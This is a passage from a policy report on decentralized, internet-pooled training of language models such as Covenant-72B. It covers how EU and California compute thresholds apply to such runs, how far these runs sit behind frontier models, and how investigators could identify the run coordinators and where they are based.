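How to count repeated work is partly settled. The European Commission counts a model that read 61 billion text tokens 164 times as having trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Covenant AI sometimes assigned overlapping text to different peers, so each peer's reading counts. Lower-precision arithmetic doesn't reduce the total, because all operations count equally. Recomputing intermediate results to save GPU memory, a common technique, does not count.

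The guidelines don't cover work lost in a crash, such as the steps that INTELLECT-1's team abandoned when it returned to a saved copy. The exemption for purely diagnostic testing may not apply to Gauntlet's validation tests, because they also determine which updates the model receives and so arguably contribute to its capabilities.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

If a developer trains a model on synthetic text that isn't publicly accessible, the compute used to generate that text counts toward the cumulative total, including compute for samples the developer later discarded. The total excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic text and compute used to train any model that generated the training text.

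This rule hardly affects Covenant-72B. About 20 percent of the 14.2 billion text tokens in its final training blend were synthetic web text, or roughly 2.8 billion tokens. Generating text needs only the first two of the six operations in the formula. If a private model as large as Covenant-72B had written all of it, the addition would have been

$$2 \times (72.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.8 \times 10^{9}) \approx 4 \times 10^{20}$$

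which is less than a thousandth of the run.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger question, because the outside machines in a run like INTELLECT-2 do nothing but generate answers. The European Commission does not mention these answers, which engineers call rollouts. They are text that a model produces for its own further training, so the rule for private synthetic data seems to fit, and under that rule unused answers count too. Suppose the machines generate $D_g$ text tokens and the developer uses a fraction $f$ of them for one update each:

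$$C \approx 2PD_g + 6PfD_g = (2 + 6f)PD_g$$

Generation makes up a quarter of the total compute if the developer uses every answer, and about 77 percent if the developer uses a tenth. In the second case, leaving generation out would omit most of the run's compute. For the general-purpose test, it is debatable whether generating an answer "directly" contributes to a parameter update.

A collective might also claim the exemption for public synthetic data by publishing its rollouts. That claim looks weak, because the Commission exempts such data on the grounds that it may be indistinguishable from other text on the public web, and a developer that organized the generation knows which text was generated.

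### Fine-tuning and borrowed base models

The Commission treats later training by the same provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. For Covenant-72B, the chat version's 14.8 billion text tokens increase the compute by about $6.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or 1.3 percent. Including this and all the rejected updates brings the total to about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. The unsettled questions therefore don't affect Covenant-72B's legal position, though they could affect that of a run close to a threshold.

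A group that modifies another organization's model faces a different test. The European Commission regards the modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This too is an indicative rule. When both stages are ordinary training on a model of the same size, the parameters cancel out:

$$6PD_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3} \times 6PD_{\text{base}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}D_{\text{base}}$$

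Someone who continued training Covenant-72B would cross this threshold after about 370 billion text tokens. Fine-tuning on the scale used for the chat version would stay far below it.

The rule matters to the collectives because several of them now start from other companies' models. INTELLECT-2 was built on QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Suppose the base model was trained on 18 trillion text tokens, as one of the small models on the Commission's list was. With 32 billion parameters, it would have taken about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Prime Intellect would have become the provider of a new model only if it used more than $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than twice the compute of the Covenant-72B run. A reinforcement learning run on mathematics and programming questions is very unlikely to have used that much.

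Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a fallback threshold of a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, or a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk category. A 32-billion-parameter model outside that category would reach the fallback threshold after updates on about 170 billion text tokens, or 130 billion if the compute for generating each token also counts. In the illustration, this threshold is about 35 times lower than the ordinary one, so a collective has a good reason to find out how much text its base model was trained on. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and data, but if the base model was in the systemic-risk category, the modified one is too.

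When a developer starts from existing weights, the EU's cumulative total also includes the compute used to train those weights. California's count appears to include it too. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. It would have covered anyone who spent at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

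### Who could prove the total

The coordinator's records are the best evidence for a run like Covenant-72B. A peer trained on about 11.8 million text tokens per round, so each accepted update represents about

$$6 \times (72.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (11.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 5.1 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

The whole run therefore comes to about 93,000 accepted updates. An investigator who obtained the validator's lists could count the updates and check the published total without knowing who the contributors were. At this model size, a run would need about 1.9 million such updates to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP.

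Public records prove less. Anyone can count the parameters in the released weights, but the weights don't show how much text the model was trained on. The Bittensor blockchain can show when an account was registered and paid, but not how many GPUs the account holder used or how many training steps they completed. Any update files that survive at Cloudflare record only the result of the training, and the validator's scores indicate only that this result improved the model. Lidin and colleagues also published intermediate versions of the model, which would help to reconstruct the order of events, but the text-token count still depends largely on what Covenant AI has reported.

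Contributors and the firms that rent GPUs to them hold another kind of evidence, machine logs and invoices. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, notes that compute providers might be able to verify usage without seeing a developer's confidential information. But in a pooled run each provider sees only its own part, so someone would have to collect the records from every contributor, including those known only by an account number.

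Erben and colleagues also suggest comparing two independent estimates. The second method in the Commission's guidelines starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

$N$ is the number of GPUs, $L$ is the running time in seconds, $H$ is the peak speed of each GPU, and $U$ is the fraction of that speed the run achieved. The method also works when contributors join or leave during the run, because one can calculate the compute separately for each period with a constant number of GPUs and add the results.

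The difficulty is estimating $U$, the fraction of the GPUs' peak performance that the run used. If a peer with eight B200s does $5.1 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP in a 20-minute training period, each GPU averages about $5.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. Nvidia's rated peak for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training is roughly $2.25 \times 10^{15}$, so the run used about a quarter of it. The European Commission assumes 50 percent in its worked examples. An investigator who had the GPU hours and used that assumption would put Covenant-72B at about $10^{24}$ FLOP, twice the better estimate. This error would be larger than any from rejected updates or fine-tuning.

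### The dispute over thresholds

Erben and colleagues defend compute as the best proxy for danger available before a model's release. Like other supporters of compute thresholds, they don't claim that it measures danger directly. Compute tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold mostly affects well-funded organizations. They recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and think the thresholds need regular revision.

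They also describe how the proxy is weakening. Some models now improve by using more computation on each answer after training, and others learn from synthetic data or from playing against themselves. Frequent updates make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

Dean Ball, an American policy writer, criticizes fixed thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, apparently from autumn 2024. He argues that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more and more small developers, so lawmakers have to keep raising it. But developers also learn to get more out of the same compute, so if lawmakers raise the threshold, capable models fall below it. His example is that models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on important benchmarks within 18 months. He adds that developers could divide a run among several facilities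 so that nobody at any one facility sees its full size, a practice Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring.

Ball was cautious about this last argument. He mainly used "decentralized" to mean training across several data centers, and he thought training on millions of personal devices was unlikely. He did not know whether training would work across machines with different owners, or on different types of hardware. It has since worked across machines with different owners for Covenant-72B and on different types of hardware for Pluralis-8B, at least at the scales of those runs.

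This part of his case is strongest against rules that require a data center to identify customers who use more than a certain amount of compute. It is weaker against thresholds for the finished model, because the total compute stays the same wherever the machines are. Kryś and colleagues make the related point that the new training methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. Detection remains a modest problem for the collectives described here, which publish their parameter and token counts and compete to announce the largest run, but it would be a serious problem with a group that wanted to stay hidden.

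Ball's argument about efficiency is harder to answer, and the collectives' own results support a version of it. Lidin and colleagues tested several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent. Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6 percent, although it took about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by the same formula, 1.75 times as much as Covenant-72B. Consilience scored 24.2 percent, no better than the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing, while LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.7 percent with less than a third of Consilience's compute. This is not a clean test of efficiency, because the models differ in their data and training methods and one exam is a narrow measure. Still, ranking these models by FLOP alone would put Consilience above LLaMA-2-7B, which scored much higher.

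These results are a good reason not to treat $10^{23}$ as a sign of danger, and the Commission doesn't. They are a weaker objection to a threshold that decides which developers must test their models and report the results. Such a threshold can include some harmless models, provided that it also includes most of the dangerous ones and regulators can add those it misses. The EU can designate models below $10^{25}$, which partly answers Ball's objection, though the Commission has to notice such a model first.

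The argument from cost is harder to apply to pooled training. A high compute total normally means that one organization could afford a very large bill. In a collective, the contributors supply the hardware, so the coordinator can be a small firm with little revenue. If such a firm coordinated a run above $10^{26}$ operations, it would meet California's compute threshold, but with revenue below $500 million it would be exempt from the law's most demanding duties.

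## How far these runs are from the frontier

Training Covenant-72B took roughly a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of 2025, and the model scores about as well on tests as one that Meta released in 2023. A regulator needs both measures, because training compute determines which legal thresholds a run crosses, and test scores are the closest available guide to what people could do with the finished model. The speed of the contributors' network matters too, because it limits what a collective could train next.

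### Training compute

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest decentralized runs between $6 \times 10^{22}$ and $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 1,000 times below the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. If the comparison starts from the top of that range, the frontier was at about $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Covenant-72B was still training then. With its final total, the ratio is

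$$\frac{6 \times 10^{26}}{4.8 \times 10^{23}} \approx 1{,}250$$

The top of the range is slightly above Covenant-72B's total and about twice the estimate for Consilience, the largest of the three finished runs that Epoch AI lists. Lidin and colleagues tested a version of Consilience from its first training run and described the project as ongoing, so the higher figure may include later training. If it does, the claim that Covenant-72B is the largest run is weaker than it appears.

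The gap has probably widened since. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally don't publish the training compute of their leading models, so outsiders can only extrapolate. Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If that continued until October 2026, frontier runs would use closer to 5,000 times as much compute as these runs.

Since March 2026, some groups have claimed records based on parameter count, which makes a short test of a huge model look like a large run. The table compares three newer runs with Covenant-72B.

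| Run | Date | Parameters | Text tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of Covenant-72B's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covenant-72B | Announced March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 1 |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 1/16 |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 1/730 |
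| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | $4.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 1/100 |

In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls the run the largest of its kind that he knows of. His company, Macrocosmos, stopped it after about two days to save money, and he presents it as a test of the system, not a finished model. Macrocosmos provisioned all 48 GPUs itself, in five American data centers, so this was distributed training by one organization rather than a collective. In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports an even larger model, with 176 billion parameters, which Jon Durbin of the Bittensor project Chutes trained across four machines in a demonstration. Such a demonstration can show that the software handles a model of that size, even if the resulting model isn't useful.

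### The trillion-parameter plan

The most ambitious plan came from Bittensor after Covenant AI left the network in April 2026. Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, known as Const, replaced Covenant AI's training project with one called Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* quotes his announcement: "We are going to train 1 Trillion." A blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, dated the run to mid-to-late May.

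By August, Teutonic had produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the description that accompanies the published weights, the model came out of a contest in which contributors separately tried to improve the current best model, using whatever data and hardware they liked. A challenger replaced the best model if a statistical test found that it predicted text better by more than a set margin. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 comparisons run over 70 days.

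This differs from averaging everyone's work every 21 minutes, and the compute it uses is much harder to count. dendriteholdings gives no total. A sound estimate would need records from every contributor, including those whose challengers lost.

Teutonic's next model is also far below a trillion parameters. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, greyAll's third-party copy of the model's description, lists 110 billion parameters and random starting weights, so training had not begun. The model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 7.3 billion of its parameters for each text token. To match Covenant-72B's compute, contributors would have to train it on about 11 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Covenant-72B was trained on.

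Memory requirements are one reason to doubt the original plan. In Covenant AI's design, every peer has to hold the whole model, so, as Cruz points out, the model can only be as large as the smallest machine the organizers accept can hold. He puts the price of a machine with eight B200s at about $50 an hour. A model with a trillion parameters would need almost 14 times the memory, or about 110 B200s per peer at nearly $700 an hour, which few volunteers could afford. Pluralis and Macrocosmos avoid the problem by splitting the model among peers.

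### Network speed

Epoch AI gives a speed of $9 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second for Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B. It estimates about $3 \times 10^{20}$ for a frontier data center such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and GPUs running at 30 percent of their peak. That would make the data center about 300 times faster.

The Templar figure is probably ten times too high. With 20 accepted peers, each training on 11.8 million text tokens in a round of about 1,270 seconds, the network's speed was

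$$\frac{20 \times (11.8 \times 10^{6}) \times 6 \times (72.7 \times 10^{9})}{1{,}270} \approx 8 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

The run took months. Templar's *Checkpoint One* gives a starting date of September 12, and BlockEden.xyz dates the announcement of the finished model to March 10. At the published speed of $9 \times 10^{17}$, the run would have taken about six days. Epoch AI's own estimate of how far such networks could expand also fits a current speed of about $9 \times 10^{16}$, so the published number may have the wrong exponent. If the lower speed is right, the Atlanta site is 3,000 to 4,000 times faster.

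Twenty peers with eight GPUs each have 160 GPUs in total, though some contributors brought more, while the largest data centers hold the equivalent of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Pluralis-8B was slower still, averaging about $9 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second over its 40 days.

### Test scores

Covenant-72B is more capable than the compute figures might suggest, though the comparison is with old models. Lidin and colleagues tested the first four models in this table. The scores for Teutonic-I come from dendriteholdings, and nobody has independently reproduced them.

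| Test (percent correct) | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 | Teutonic-I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 | 75.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 63.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 | 49.0 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 79.4 |
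| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 | 77.4 |

The most useful comparison is K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters that the LLM360 project trained in an ordinary cluster. Its training on 1.4 trillion text tokens took about $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B's. Across the full set of seven tests, Covenant-72B won three and K2 won four, mostly by small margins. Training over the internet therefore seems to have reduced quality only slightly at this scale. The evidence is not conclusive, since the two models learned from different data with different recipes, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. Results for the chat versions are also mixed. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Covenant-72B's chat version scored 26.3 percent and K2's scored 19.1, but on simpler word problems they scored 63.9 and 79.0 percent.

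Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven tests. So in March 2026, a collective had roughly matched an open model from 2023 that was behind GPT-4 when it came out.

Old and new models are harder to compare on a single test, because recent models get nearly everything right on the older ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks to put them on one scale. From the developers' published results, Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 142.3 for OpenAI's o1, which came out at about the same time, and its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives 167 for that model. INTELLECT-1 was about 44 points behind the frontier when it appeared, and the frontier has since risen by about another 25. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in 2023.

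Epoch AI also found that INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a small Qwen coding model that Alibaba trained with similar compute at around the same time. This suggests that INTELLECT-1 trailed the frontier mostly because it used less compute, not because of its training method.

If Teutonic-I's scores hold up, an 8.6-billion-parameter model overtook Covenant-72B on most tests within five months. That would fit Epoch AI's expectation that better algorithms and hardware will keep decentralized models from trailing too far behind. But dendriteholdings doesn't name the 12 datasets in the contest's data configuration or say whether anyone checked them for test questions. Contributors could also have used their own training data, so nobody can yet rule out that some trained on the answers.

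### Whether the gap could close

Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, against five times a year at the frontier. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. For a gap of $G$ and yearly growth factors $g_c$ for collectives and $g_f$ for the frontier, the time to catch up is

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln (g_c / g_f)} = \frac{\ln 1{,}000}{\ln (20/5)} \approx 5.0 \text{ years}$$

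Epoch AI says collectives would take five and a half years to catch up with the frontier, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000 times. The growth rates affect this time much more than the size of the gap does. Doubling the gap adds only six months, but if collectives grew tenfold a year rather than twentyfold, catching up from 1,000 times behind would take ten years instead of five.

Recent growth in compute seems to have been slower than the long-run average of 20 times a year. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and the two results came out about 16 months apart, which works out to growth of just under five times a year. At that rate, collectives would only keep pace with the frontier. The two runs started slightly less than a year apart, and measured that way growth was closer to ten times a year. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but the long-run average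 starts from tiny experiments in 2020, whose compute was easy to multiply. None of the newer runs in the table of training compute came close to Covenant-72B.

Collectives are much closer to legal thresholds than to the frontier. If a collective's runs grew 20-fold each year, starting from Covenant-72B in March 2026, they would pass $10^{25}$ FLOP, where the EU presumes systemic risk, after about a year and California's threshold of $10^{26}$ after about 1.8 years. If they grew fivefold each year, they would pass the EU threshold after almost two years and California's after about 3.3. A regulator could therefore face a systemic-risk model with dozens of anonymous contributors by early 2028, even if collectives never gained on the largest companies.

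### Where the hardware would come from

Epoch AI doesn't expect internet connections to be the main obstacle to larger runs. It calculated that INTELLECT-1's design, with more compression, could have trained a model eight times larger with about 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with training could allow another fourfold increase in compute, bringing a run to about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Covenant AI already compresses its updates more heavily than this calculation assumes. The harder question is how many machines people would lend, which Epoch AI estimates using three comparisons.

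The volunteer project Folding@home reached $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per second at its peak. (Long gives about half this figure, probably because the two sources count operations differently.) A network that fast could perform about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days, comparable to the training of GPT-4. That is below today's frontier but above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Volunteers might contribute less to a language model, since Folding@home peaked in 2020, when many people wanted to help with pandemic research.

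Epoch AI estimated that the Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion by multiplying the network's total speed by the hardware cost per unit of speed. The same money would buy roughly a one-gigawatt AI data center, which could train a model with $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. But a Bitcoin machine earns a fairly predictable return from work that anyone can check almost instantly, whereas in decentralized training a validator has to use considerable computing to judge each contribution. Investors might not put the same sums into a system where a validator's score determines their income.

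Idle chips are the largest and least certain source of compute. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s worldwide, and the largest data centers each hold less than 2 percent of that total. In principle, a collective could match one of those sites with 2 percent of the world's AI chips, if those chips were idle at the same time and their owners agreed to lend them. Epoch AI thinks collectives will only ever get access to a fraction of the world's chips and doesn't estimate its size.

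Epoch AI used Folding@home and Bitcoin to estimate that the largest networks could expand 30 to 3,000 times and train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute, partly by running for longer. It expected this to allow three to six more years of rapid growth. At 20 times a year, though, a factor of 50 would last only 1.3 years and a factor of 5,000 only 2.8. Even in the most optimistic case, a collective would take about three years to reach the Bitcoin level of $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and a frontier growing fivefold a year would by then be around 20 times higher. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that collectives are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, unless frontier growth slows sharply.

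Evidence since that estimate is mixed. Pluralis had more offers of hardware than it could use. Avraham and colleagues capped their run at 60 outside machines at a time and reached the cap within two days. They counted 612 internet addresses that tried to join, of which 404 never got in. They accepted only consumer cards and one data-center model, so the total supply may be larger. But even if admitting everyone had made the run ten times faster, the Atlanta data center would still have been more than 3,000 times faster than that.

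Covenant AI, by contrast, had trouble recruiting peers with expensive hardware, even though they were paid in cryptocurrency. Templar had announced a target of at least 1.2 trillion text tokens, but the run ended at about 1.1 trillion, after fewer peers had joined than the team expected. People with gaming cards seem easier to recruit than people with eight B200s, which favors designs like Pluralis's that split the model.

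Adding peers also brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI cites tests of DiLoCo by Charles and colleagues in which going from one node to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same factor, then with $N$ nodes the loss is

$$1.5^{\log_8 N} \approx N^{0.195}$$

By this estimate, a network of 20 peers would need about 1.8 times as much compute as a data center to train an equally good model, and a network of 10,000 would need about 6 times as much. Extending a trend from eight nodes to 10,000 is risky, and newer methods may do better. In the small test by Sarfi and colleagues, SparseLoCo with eight peers almost equaled ordinary training.

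Decentralized runs also use their hardware less efficiently than data centers do. Avraham and colleagues processed 63 percent as much text per unit of rated GPU capacity as a conventional H100 cluster. Cruz reports about 65 percent of data-center speed for Orion-100B, but on GPUs that he says cost a fraction as much. If those prices hold for longer runs, cheap hardware could make up for the lost efficiency, and a collective could grow through paying customers as well as volunteers.

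### Starting from another company's model

These distances apply to models that a collective trains from scratch. A group that downloads a strong open model and improves it starts with all of that model's capability. If INTELLECT-2's base model was trained on 18 trillion text tokens, its training used seven times as much compute as Covenant-72B's, and Prime Intellect only had to download the result.

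Reinforcement learning also suits scattered machines. Pluralis reports that generating answers often takes more than 90 percent of a reinforcement learning run's time. INTELLECT-2 combined the output of more than 800 nodes. In that run, according to Epoch AI, the outside machines used four times as much compute as the central ones, partly because Prime Intellect discarded batches of attempts that the model could not learn from.

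Prime Intellect went back to a central cluster to train INTELLECT-3. Epoch AI thinks the model's success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs, because the same kind of training can work with outside machines. That is technically plausible, but Prime Intellect had more experience with outside contributors than almost anyone and still preferred a cluster once it could afford one, so decentralized training may not have been worth the trouble commercially. Nous, by contrast, chose decentralized training for Hermes 4.3.

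A collective that builds on open models can be about as close to the frontier as the best one it can download. It depends on companies such as Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance continuing to publish their weights. If they stopped, it would have to keep building on aging models or train its own from scratch. A regulator who counts only the compute its contributors supplied could badly underestimate the resulting model.

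## Finding the coordinator and where it is based

To find the coordinator of a run, an investigator can ask who can start it, change its code, admit or exclude peers, pay them, stop the run and publish the weights. The investigator needs a record to support each answer, because descriptions of these groups are often imprecise. For example, Prime Intellect is a corporation with a chief executive and outside investors, but a directory on ethereum.org, the Ethereum blockchain's website, labels it a DAO, a group that governs itself by token votes.

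### Six powers and the records behind them

| Power | Where to look | What may remain unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start the run | The announcement; the blockchain account that registered the run | Who owns the account |
| Change the code | The owner and change history of the code repository | Whether peers have to use the new version |
| Admit or exclude peers | The joining instructions; the validator's lists | Who operates the validator |
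| Pay peers | The token rules; transactions on the blockchain | Who can alter the rules |
| Stop the run | The keys to the network; the accounts at storage companies | Whether the key holders follow someone else's instructions |
| Publish the weights | The model's download page and license | Whether other people have copies |

Most of these records lead only to an account name or a blockchain address. A company register, a securities filing or the terms of service can connect the name to a legal person. Terms of service are especially useful because they usually identify the contracting party and the law that governs the contract.

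A power that someone has used is better evidence than one that exists on paper. When Covenant AI cut the outer learning rate in the middle of its run, every peer had to follow or lose its pay, which says more about control than any statement of principles. It also matters whether anyone could have reversed the decision. If one company decides and nobody else in the run can overrule it, that company is the coordinator, whatever it calls itself. (What the law then requires of a coordinator depends on the statute.)

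### Prime Intellect

INTELLECT-1 is an easy case. Prime Intellect held every power on the list except payment, which did not arise because the contributors were donors.

The company's legal identity is also fairly clear. edgar.tools' *Prime Intellect raises $82.5M in private equity offering* (2026) summarizes a notice that the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on July 1, which lists the issuer as Prime Intellect, Inc. The company had raised about $82.5 million from nine investors since June 3. That is less than the $130 million it announced in July, so the notice probably covers only part of the round.

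"Inc." indicates a corporation but not the state that registered it. Sacra puts the headquarters in San Francisco, and the investor CoinFund lists locations in San Francisco and in Dover, the capital of Delaware. Many American companies incorporate in Delaware and have little more than an address there, so the Dover entry fits reports that Prime Intellect is a Delaware corporation. But the entry is weak evidence, because CoinFund's listing also gives the company ten employees at most, which is hard to believe of a firm that claims more than 6,000 customers. The original notice should settle the question, since the SEC's form has fields for the state of incorporation and the names of executives and directors.

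American courts generally consider a corporation at home where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of business. If the reports are right, someone with a claim against Prime Intellect could therefore sue it in Delaware or California. The law governing a contributor's dispute with the company would depend on the terms the contributor accepted.

The company's early plans would have made the answer less simple. Prime Intellect (2024) promised contributors shared ownership and proposed collective governance, which Fortune (2024) reported would extend to the model itself. In the INTELLECT runs, however, Prime Intellect made the main decisions itself. Sacra still describes a scheme that gives contributors stakes in models, but lists it as one way the company could expand its market. An investigator who relied on the 2024 plans would look for a group of co-owners and might overlook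 the corporation.

### Nous Research and the Psyche Foundation

Nous Research's *Terms of Service* identify the company as Nous Research, Inc., a Delaware corporation. California law governs the agreement. Most disputes go to an arbitrator in Cupertino, and both sides accept the jurisdiction of the federal courts in San Francisco. These clauses bind customers who accept the terms, but not regulators or strangers harmed by a model. Either party can still go to public agencies.

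The terms may not cover people who lend GPUs either. They define Nous's platform as its portal, inference service, Forge application, chat page and merchandise shop, but don't list Psyche. A Psyche contributor would need a separate document to know which law applies.

For the early runs on Psyche, the evidence of control points mainly to Nous Research. In *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, the company said it planned to screen compute providers for its test network at first, and it invited anyone who wanted to join to write in. It also intended to train its own next models there. The suppliers in its first public test, in 2024, were also easy to identify. Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster provided the computing for a 15-billion-parameter model.

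The existence of a Psyche Foundation makes it less certain who now controls the coordinator and where they are based. Nous's announcement doesn't mention the foundation, and the foundation's name doesn't show where it is registered or whether it decides anything. A registry entry would show its domicile. The best record of control is probably on the Solana blockchain, where a program normally has an upgrade authority, an address that can replace the program's code. Anyone can look up that address. If it belongs to Nous, the foundation has little power over the coordinator program, whatever powers its charter gives it. If it belongs to the foundation, the investigator should find out who appoints the foundation's directors.

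### Bittensor

Covenant-72B's coordinator was Covenant AI, which depended on a larger network called Bittensor. Bittensor consists of subnets, separate projects that each have an owner, a token and a group of machines whose operators compete for pay. Covenant AI ran its training project on Subnet 3. It counts as the coordinator because it held most of the six powers and probably operated the validator as well.

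Covenant AI did not control Bittensor, the underlying network. Blockworks' *Token Transparency Bittensor*, a disclosure page that refers to events up to June 2026, describes the work as divided among several bodies. Blockworks rates the disclosure as partial, with six gaps.

- The Rao Foundation develops the core software and operates the authority nodes, the only computers that may add blocks to the chain.
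- The Opentensor Foundation handles official announcements, events and community programs. It also employs the three members of the Triumvirate, who hold the network's upgrade keys.
- Latent Holdings, an independent company, maintains the documentation and some of the developer tools.
- Holders of TAO, Bittensor's main token, can influence which subnets receive newly created tokens, but have no vote on upgrades.

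Only the Triumvirate can pause the blockchain or change its software, and any two of its three members are enough to do so. This rule protects the network if one member loses a key or has it stolen. It gives much less protection if their employer, the Opentensor Foundation, instructs all three. Opentensor has not published the members' names or said who currently leads the foundation.

Some descriptions of Bittensor also mention a Senate, whose seats go to the accounts with the most delegated stake. Blockworks lists the Senate's members as undisclosed, but also reports that the chain's software has no Senate or other voting module. A lawyer who relied only on the governance documents could waste time trying to identify the members of a body that has no vote.

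Covenant AI shared control over payment more widely than any of its other powers. If Blockworks' description also fits the period of the run, TAO holders largely determined how much new money reached the subnet by choosing where to stake their tokens. Validators' scores then determined each peer's share. The Triumvirate could change the rules for both steps. Covenant AI could therefore set the standard for good work but could not guarantee that the network would pay for it.

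### The April 2026 dispute

On April 9, 2026, about a month after announcing the finished model, Covenant AI said it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported the statement by Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare. Dare wrote that builders and investors had come to Bittensor because of a promise that "no single entity controls it", and he called that promise a lie. He said that the Triumvirate only looked like shared government, and that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled it, resisted giving up authority and made changes whenever he chose.

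Dare accused Steeves of suspending the flow of new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own community channels, and retiring its subnet infrastructure without agreement. He also accused Steeves of selling large, visible amounts of tokens during conflicts to put economic pressure on the team. Dare described these actions as punishment by someone who says publicly that he no longer runs the network.

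That last remark implies that Steeves publicly disclaims control, but he did not address Dare's accusations in the replies The Block quoted. He wrote that the departure would produce Bittensor's first subnets to "run headless and as true commodities". He then announced "lock-based subnet ownership", under which a team's claim to a subnet would depend on how long it committed its tokens. Investors would see well in advance if an owner unlocked its tokens, and could move their support to another team or a software agent.

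Mark Jefferey, a partner at Bittensor Fund, defended the network, saying that Bittensor was much more than Subnet 3 and would carry on without it. Some users complained that Covenant AI had left without warning its community. The price of TAO fell nearly 16 percent within two hours, from $338 to $285, and then recovered to $294. BTC-ECHO, a German cryptocurrency news site, put the day's fall at about 18 percent.

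BTC-ECHO cautioned the next day that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. According to a later Blockworks page, two employees of one foundation can change the whole network without asking token holders. This supports part of Dare's case, since it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no single entity controls the network.

The evidence that Steeves personally directed those employees is circumstantial. He was Opentensor's chief executive until February 2026, two months before the dispute. He is now a core developer at the Rao Foundation, which runs the authority nodes, and is the only person whose role there the foundation has disclosed. He also announced a new ownership rule for the network on the evening of the dispute, as though he expected others to adopt it. This suggests he has a great deal of influence, but he could have that as a former chief executive without being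 able to give orders.

Blockchain records could answer some of the remaining questions. If someone used the upgrade keys to cut off Covenant AI's tokens, the transaction should show which two keys signed it. If the flow fell because large holders moved their stakes elsewhere, those movements should be visible too. Neither record would show who gave the instructions or why, and the loss of moderation rights on a chat service would probably leave no public trace.

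The subnet survived and now hosts Teutonic, the project that replaced Covenant AI's. Covenant AI said it would continue decentralized training outside Bittensor and announce new projects soon, but it is unclear whether any of them has become a new run. The change of project did not affect who made Covenant-72B, so Covenant AI is still the first place to take questions about that model.

### Where each body is based

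The American companies are much easier to locate than the foundations. "Unconfirmed" in this table means that an investigator still needs a register entry or a contract.

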